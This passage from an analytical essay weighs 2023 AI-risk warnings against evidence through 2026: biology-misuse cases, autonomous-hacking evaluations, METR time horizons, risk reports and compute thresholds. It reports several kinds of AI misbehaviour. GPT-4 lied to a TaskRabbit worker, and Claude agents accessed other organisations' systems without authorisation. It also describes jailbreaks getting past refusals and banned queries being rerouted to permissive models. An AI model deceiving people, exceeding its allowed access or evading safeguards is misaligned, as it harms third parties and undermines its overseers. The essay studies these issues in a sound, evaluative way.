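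In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help develop vaccines, but they planned to do it at a military research institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers limited this researcher to weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left under ordinary protections a year earlier. Anthropic judged that these models had given mainly clerical help.

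The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. One user had the much newer Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers did not block the request. The remaining two researchers were redesigning toxins and venoms, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had built its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and this work fell outside that target.

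Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", a stronger description than the published evidence supports.

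The timing also gives some reason for suspicion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that one of its researchers had announced two days earlier that he was resigning over safety. But the disclosure was unflattering, since it included several failures of Anthropic's own controls.

The cases show that trained scientists, some linked to military institutions, went to considerable trouble to use American AI models for research that could also serve a weapons programme. They provide little evidence for or against Amodei's forecast about AI supplying expertise that people lacked, because these users already had the expertise and nobody knows how far they would have got without Claude. Anthropic also picked the most notable cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions,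 it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic's assurances became weaker between 2025 and 2026. It said that Claude Opus 4 had been well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, which is compatible with its earlier failure to rule out help to novices. It could no longer rule out meaningful help to sophisticated users from its newest models, so it restricted a much wider range of biological questions on them.

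Expert opinion is no more precise. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey question groups a present danger with one two to three years away, which is how far off Amodei put the danger in 2023.

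"Disrupted" also overstates what Anthropic achieved in the chikungunya case. The scientists reached Claude through a service whose operators were back within days of being banned. The operators then used code largely written by Claude to send the service's biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and the research continued.

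## Whether AI became dangerous at hacking

By December 2026, the evidence showed that AI models could carry out serious hacking attacks without human help, although the catastrophic harm mentioned in 2023 had not occurred. This evidence is more direct than the evidence on biology, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can safely let one attempt a biological attack.

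### What the white paper claimed

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a frontier model might have "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm", but did not say how to recognise such capabilities. They reasoned in a footnote that AI systems already helped people write and debug code, and that someone who can find a flaw to fix it can also find one to exploit. If AI automated this work, they argued, attackers could do a great deal of damage.

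The paper conceded that defenders might gain more than attackers, but only if they could find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers could find and exploit them. Tests of a model therefore can't settle the claim about harm, because a model that is excellent at finding flaws could leave the world's computers either more or less secure.

Amodei's warning of misuse on a grand scale also covered hacking, with the same window as biology, July 2025 to July 2026.

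### From beginners' exercises to a whole network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts these tasks by how much experience a person would need. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed half. During 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

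AISI's specialists also estimated how long each task would take a human expert. In early 2023, the tasks that models could complete half the time would have taken an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they would have taken more than an hour. AISI estimated that this task length was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which implies growth of almost sixfold a year instead of almost threefold.

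So the results available in early 2024 provided little support for the warning. Even the later results came from tests of isolated skills, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across several machines.

The first strong evidence from a real attack came in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

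Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check its account. If the account is right, it shows that AI saved skilled attackers a lot of labour, but not that it gave them an ability they lacked. The campaign fell within the period Amodei had forecast, but a few successes among 30 targets are hardly large-scale misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

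Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model's reported ability to find, on its own, thousands of flaws in major operating systems alarmed the White House, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the US think tank CSIS. Anthropic gave access only to partners in critical industries because of the risk, as ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) noted. Withholding its best model meant giving up sales, so the decision is better evidence of real concern than a warning alone would be.

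Outside testing gives a firmer basis for judging the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

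It failed on another simulation, of an industrial control system. A newer version solved that simulation in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

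The Last Ones was an easy target compared with real companies. AISI had built a weak route into it, nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The test of December 2026

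To find out, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. The table combines these results with times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

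| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

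The models received a goal and no further help. AISI found that they did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations, where a model could get further by applying known methods well.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

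Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits of the test from the institute's technical report. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The models only had to gain control of one part of the network, and did not have to steal anything or cause damage.

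The setup error matters most for judging whether these models can break into a company from outside. The test shows that they can take over a hardened network when they start partly inside it, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The lack of a security team matters more for predicting harm, because a typical run lasted at least 15 hours and real defenders might have noticed the attack in that time.

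Twelve successes in twelve runs also don't establish that the model almost always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. All the runs were on the same network, so they measure how reliably the model can beat that network but not how many others it could beat.

Other features of the test could have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model might improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the kind of help that matters most for the 2023 warnings about misuse.

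Even with these limits, the cost is strikingly low. At $168 a run, attacking a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000, and the attacker would not need a specialist for each one. Skilled teams could break into company networks long before AI, but an attack may now require little labour.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also gets the rating if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

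OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 2 September, Kovacs reported in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (2026) that OpenAI now said the model had reached it. In 2025, no developer had said outright that a model had reached a comparable level for biology.

AISI said its results supported the rating, particularly the criterion about new attacks on hardened targets. This confirmation is valuable because AISI does not sell AI models. But results from one simulated network cannot show that a model meets the other criterion, which concerns many real critical systems.

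Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds evidence from a wider range of targets. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested the models on 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but still failed more than 60%.

### Whether the jump was sudden

The white paper's case for regulation rested partly on the claim that dangerous capabilities could arise unpredictably and go undetected. How sudden the progress looks depends a lot on the test. One OpenAI model never succeeded on Zero Energy and the next always did, while the success rate on Irregular's challenges rose from 15% to 38% between the same two models.

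Success rates on simulated attacks exaggerate improvements in a model's ability, as they do for any task with many steps. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally difficult and a model could not recover from a mistake, increasing its accuracy per step from 90% to about 96% would raise its success rate from 3% to 30%, the rate Claude Mythos Preview first achieved.

This can't be the whole explanation, because progress also sped up on AISI's measure of task length, which does not depend on one long attack. AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both projections, though AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend.

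The December results also surprised the people who build these tests. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in hacking during 2025.

It was therefore clear for years that AI was getting better at hacking, but not how fast it would improve in 2026. This supports the white paper's argument that such capabilities are hard to predict, but not its concern that they could go undetected, because Anthropic and OpenAI identified them and restricted access before wide release. Testing worked better than the white paper suggested it might, at least at companies that chose to do it.

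Only five months passed between Claude Mythos Preview's first success on a weakly defended network and OpenAI's declaration that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. A government that waited for the first result before starting to write rules would have had five months to finish them before that declaration.

### Attacks so far

The harm has been much smaller than the capability might suggest. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the start of November, officials still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

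Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and attackers had reportedly used one of the tools involved to compromise the European Commission. The two November statements may be consistent, since attackers can use AI more often without the total number of attacks rising as fast. The agency might also have received more reports between the two.

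These attacks were less advanced than the ones in AISI's tests. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that attackers could already get the capabilities the tools gave them. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, mostly against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much.

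Some of the intrusions in 2026 occurred when AI agents being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI reached external computer systems, rather than in deliberate attacks.

No attack publicly attributed to AI by early December 2026 seems to have caused catastrophic harm. This is only weak evidence that the danger is small. The most capable models had been available for about three months, under restrictions, and victims of espionage may not discover it for a long time. Investigators also can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. The NCSC expected worse attacks to come, and its November announcement was headlined *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*.

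### What defenders gained

Defenders have benefited from the same abilities. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but did not say how many of these fixes depended on it.

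Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models defensively, to look for errors in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. AISI found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI is a single organisation with unusual expertise in AI, so others may find this harder.

Fixing many flaws does not necessarily make a system much safer. Suppose, for illustration, that some software has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each unfixed flaw. If the developer fixes 95 of them, the attacker still has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the remaining five. If the developer fixes 99, the chance falls to 20%. Most of the benefit may therefore come only once defenders have removed nearly all the flaws that AI can find.

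A patch also protects only the organisations that install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Software companies can use AI to write fixes quickly, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to test and apply them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. A defender's AI that crashes a computer disrupts the organisation it was supposed to protect, whereas an attacker loses little from the same mistake.

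By the end of 2026, defenders had therefore only partly met the white paper's condition that they patch flaws more effectively than attackers exploit them. The makers of major software seemed to be keeping up, but many of their customers were not.

Restricted access gives defenders some extra time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got through Astra's safeguards. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight jailbreaks would have about an even chance of success. However, OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

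Open-weight models have no such controls. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from a previous six to ten months. That is shorter than the one to two years Anderljung and colleagues gave as a rule of thumb in 2023. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. It could take longer, since the jump to GPT-6 Astra was unusually large and other developers may not be able to copy it as quickly.

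## From AutoGPT to working agents, 2023 to 2026

The systems that broke into AISI's test networks were agents, meaning AI that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents existed in 2023, but they were so unreliable that Amodei mentioned AutoGPT to the Senate only as a sign of where the technology was going. The warnings about loss of control depended on agents getting much better, because a chatbot that only answers questions has few ways to act against anyone's wishes.

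### A loop around GPT-4

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report on it, and AutoGPT then repeated four steps:

1. It sent GPT-4 the goal, a list of available commands and a record of recent work.
2. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as searching the web or saving a file.
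3. AutoGPT ran the command, after asking the user for permission unless the user had switched this off.
4. It added the result to the record and began again.

BabyAGI, a similar program from the same spring, kept a list of tasks that GPT-4 extended and reordered as it worked. Neither program changed GPT-4 itself. OpenAI had trained the model to answer people's questions but had not specifically prepared it to work alone for hours.

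Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at OpenAI, called programs like AutoGPT the next frontier of prompt engineering, and enthusiasts hoped they would soon run small businesses. One user gave a version named ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but got no further.

AutoGPT usually failed at ordinary goals too. It often repeated the same search because GPT-4's input no longer included the record that the search had failed. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at once, so a few web pages were enough to displace the record of earlier work. AutoGPT stored old results in a database and retrieved passages that resembled the current step, but these were not always the ones it needed. GPT-4 also invented facts that later steps relied on. Asking it to criticise its own plans helped only a little, since it tended to miss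 mistakes it had just made.

### How errors accumulate

As in the simulated attacks, small errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 95% reliable per step would therefore complete a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable would complete it 82% of the time.

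By the same formula, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 14 steps when p is 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Reducing the error rate tenfold multiplies this length by about ten, so a steady fall in errors can produce exponential growth in the length of task an agent can complete.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed. Each word carries some risk of taking the answer off course, so a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong. But this assumes that mistakes are permanent. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step becomes

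p + (1 − p) × r

If the agent gets 95% of steps right on the first try (p) and repairs 80% of its mistakes (r), 99% of steps end up correct. It then completes the 20-step task 82% of the time instead of 36%, although it makes mistakes just as often as before. Programming suits this kind of repair because a program that crashes usually produces an error message, while a false claim in a market report does not.

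The independence assumption can also overstate an agent's reliability. AutoGPT's mistakes stayed in its record and made further mistakes more likely, so its chance of success could fall faster than the formula predicts.

### The tests of 2023

Before AutoGPT existed, researchers from the group that later became METR connected an early version of GPT-4 to a simple loop that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. They tested whether it could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down, and found that it could not. In a widely reported episode, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was a person with poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A researcher had helped it, so the episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but not that it could plan and carry out a deception alone.

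The same group published a broader test that August. The group built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks relevant to surviving without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tested more ordinary work. It contains 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and its fix must pass the project's own tests. The best model at first, Claude 2, solved just under 2%. By August 2025 the leading score was about 75%, according to a comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The later score comes from a subset that people had checked for unfair problems, which accounts for only a small part of the rise.

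### What changed by 2025

Developers began to train models on whole tasks. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, can reward a model for solving an equation or for repairing a program over 50 actions. This training gives models practice at recovering from their own mistakes, which GPT-4 had mostly lacked. Reasoning at length also gave models more chances to spot an error before acting on it.

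Longer context helped agents lose less of their work. By 2025, leading models could take in 200,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one), compared with about 8,000 for the standard GPT-4. An agent could keep a day's error messages in context and write itself a summary when space ran out. Agents also had tools better suited to the job. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code could search a project, edit files and run tests directly, whereas AutoGPT had mostly browsed web pages meant for people.

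Claude Code uses much the same basic loop as AutoGPT. It sends a model a goal and a record of earlier steps, runs the command the model chooses and returns the result.

### Measuring agents by the length of the task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common scale for this progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent usually finishes several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

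METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

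Here t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is 50%.

The table gives METR's estimates as reported by emptysqua.re, tdo and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
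| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 to 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but growth was speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half that, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low.

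GPT-5's results show that the assumption of independent steps describes modern agents poorly. If its chance of failure had been the same for every minute of work, it would have completed 44-minute tasks 80% of the time. According to tdo, it reached that rate only on 25-minute tasks. But it failed long tasks less often than the assumption predicts. A curve through the published task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time gives it a 13% chance on a task ten times the 50% length, compared with 0.1% if failures were independent. This is because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and always failed about a third, so trying again helps only with the rest.

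### What is wrong with the scale

The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the 2025 rate of doubling, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. It is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks left that the model could fail. METR (2026) also acknowledged that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

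The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the estimates of human time were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

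Equal multiples on the scale may not represent equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the progress of 2024 less impressive than it looks, since most of it was in that range. It does not diminish the progress of 2025, when the best models went from under an hour to about five hours.

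METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Each one comes with full instructions and usually a program to mark the result, and METR times people who have no prior knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new contractor could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart as if it showed that AI is about to replace a large share of knowledge workers.

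*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next version in November, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks to try to address some of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress on some tasks and weaker results on work that calls for judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

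### Agents at work

An agent can save time on a task without making its user more productive overall. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, before most of the models in the table, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. It's still a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed.

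Even a large gain in coding speed may produce few extra products, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade somebody to use it. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a software release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by only 30%.

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on agents doing AI research. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November figures are less impressive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involved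 in running finished models. Since agents failed to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, they can presumably finish multi-day ones only in favourable cases.

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the lengths extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times Google's. His September numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reach that success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

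Naam is right that there is a gap, but the 80% standard probably exaggerates it. Some real requests are impossible for anyone to complete, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% are like that, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real research. That is well below the benchmark figures for the best models of 2026, but well above anything an agent could do in 2023.

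### Whether anyone lost control

Bengio warned in 2023 that people could lose control of an AI system within a few years. No public incident outside an experiment by December 2026 seems to fit his description of a system that resists being switched off in pursuit of its own goal.

Some incidents came closer than anything in 2023. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. An agent that believes it is attacking a practice target isn't obviously disobeying anyone, so the incidents are weak evidence that Claude resists control.

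These incidents are stronger evidence that people were not watching closely enough. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after missing it in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic has slightly raised its estimate of the danger. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its models would act on goals of their own and contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

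Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with several claims: that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of model misbehavior. If all of these claims were well supported, a mistake about one would matter less.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards.

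Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the level of access that Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review also covered only one company's models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot that METR ran earlier in the year, which examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

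Limits on what AI can do provide only brief reassurance while its capabilities are growing. If the length of task an agent can complete keeps doubling as fast as it did in 2025, it will grow more than sixfold in a year. These limits are also becoming harder to demonstrate, because the best models now pass most of the tests that used to reveal them.

The limits could disappear quickly if AI sped up AI research itself. METR examined that risk with much fuller access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Newsroom America, a related METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily judge that study because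 Anthropic redacted much of it.

The 2023 warning about loss of control remains unconfirmed, though three and a half years without such an event is only weak evidence against it. The reason for thinking people are safe has changed since 2023, when agents could barely complete a ten-minute task. In 2026, the case for safety depended on judgments about the limits of what agents could do, and the tests used to make those judgments were becoming too easy for the best models.

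### The people who dismissed agents

AutoGPT was useless for serious work in 2023, as skeptical users concluded at the time. Reliable coding agents took about two more years and still needed supervision, so enthusiasts were wrong to expect AutoGPT to run businesses within months.

Many people who dismissed agents gave no date, so events can't show that their timing was wrong. Others went further and said AutoGPT's failures would persist because errors always accumulate, and they were wrong. AutoGPT's loop was adequate, but GPT-4 was not good enough at noticing its own mistakes.

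This would have been hard to know at the time. METR did not publish its trend until March 2025, and the best horizon stayed under ten minutes for more than a year after GPT-4's release. A sceptic who checked on agents in the spring of 2024 would have found them hardly better than before and could reasonably have felt vindicated. By that October, the best horizon had reached 20 to 30 minutes.

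## Whether the compute thresholds of 2023 caught the models that mattered

Researchers can measure an agent's time horizon only after developers have built it. Lawmakers who wanted safety duties to begin during development needed a test they could apply earlier, so in 2023 they chose training compute. The lower of their two thresholds has probably caught every leading model whose developer raised its safeguards. It also caught dozens of models that nobody considered dangerous, and it missed some open-weight models that were about as capable as models that worried their developers.

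### Why lawmakers chose compute

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act that December. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents.

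The two thresholds imply different views of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU set its threshold at about half that amount, so it covered models already in use. The American threshold was almost five times GPT-4's compute and applied only to models that did not yet exist. The American threshold fits better with the 2023 white paper, which conceded that existing models did not seem severely dangerous.

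In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of compute on practical grounds. A company can calculate its training compute with little effort, and the firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Developers can't easily use less compute without getting a worse model. The thresholds also spare universities and most start-ups, because at 2024 prices the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26.

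Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, which usually makes the model more skilled, and a more skilled model can pose more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and the one between skill and risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in the summer of 2023, expected two problems with compute thresholds. New methods might need less compute or use it differently, and strict duties would tempt companies to count their compute creatively. Similarly, because US banks must report transactions above $10,000, many people split large payments into smaller ones.

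### How to estimate a model's compute

For a language model, a simple formula gives the approximate compute of pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

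The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

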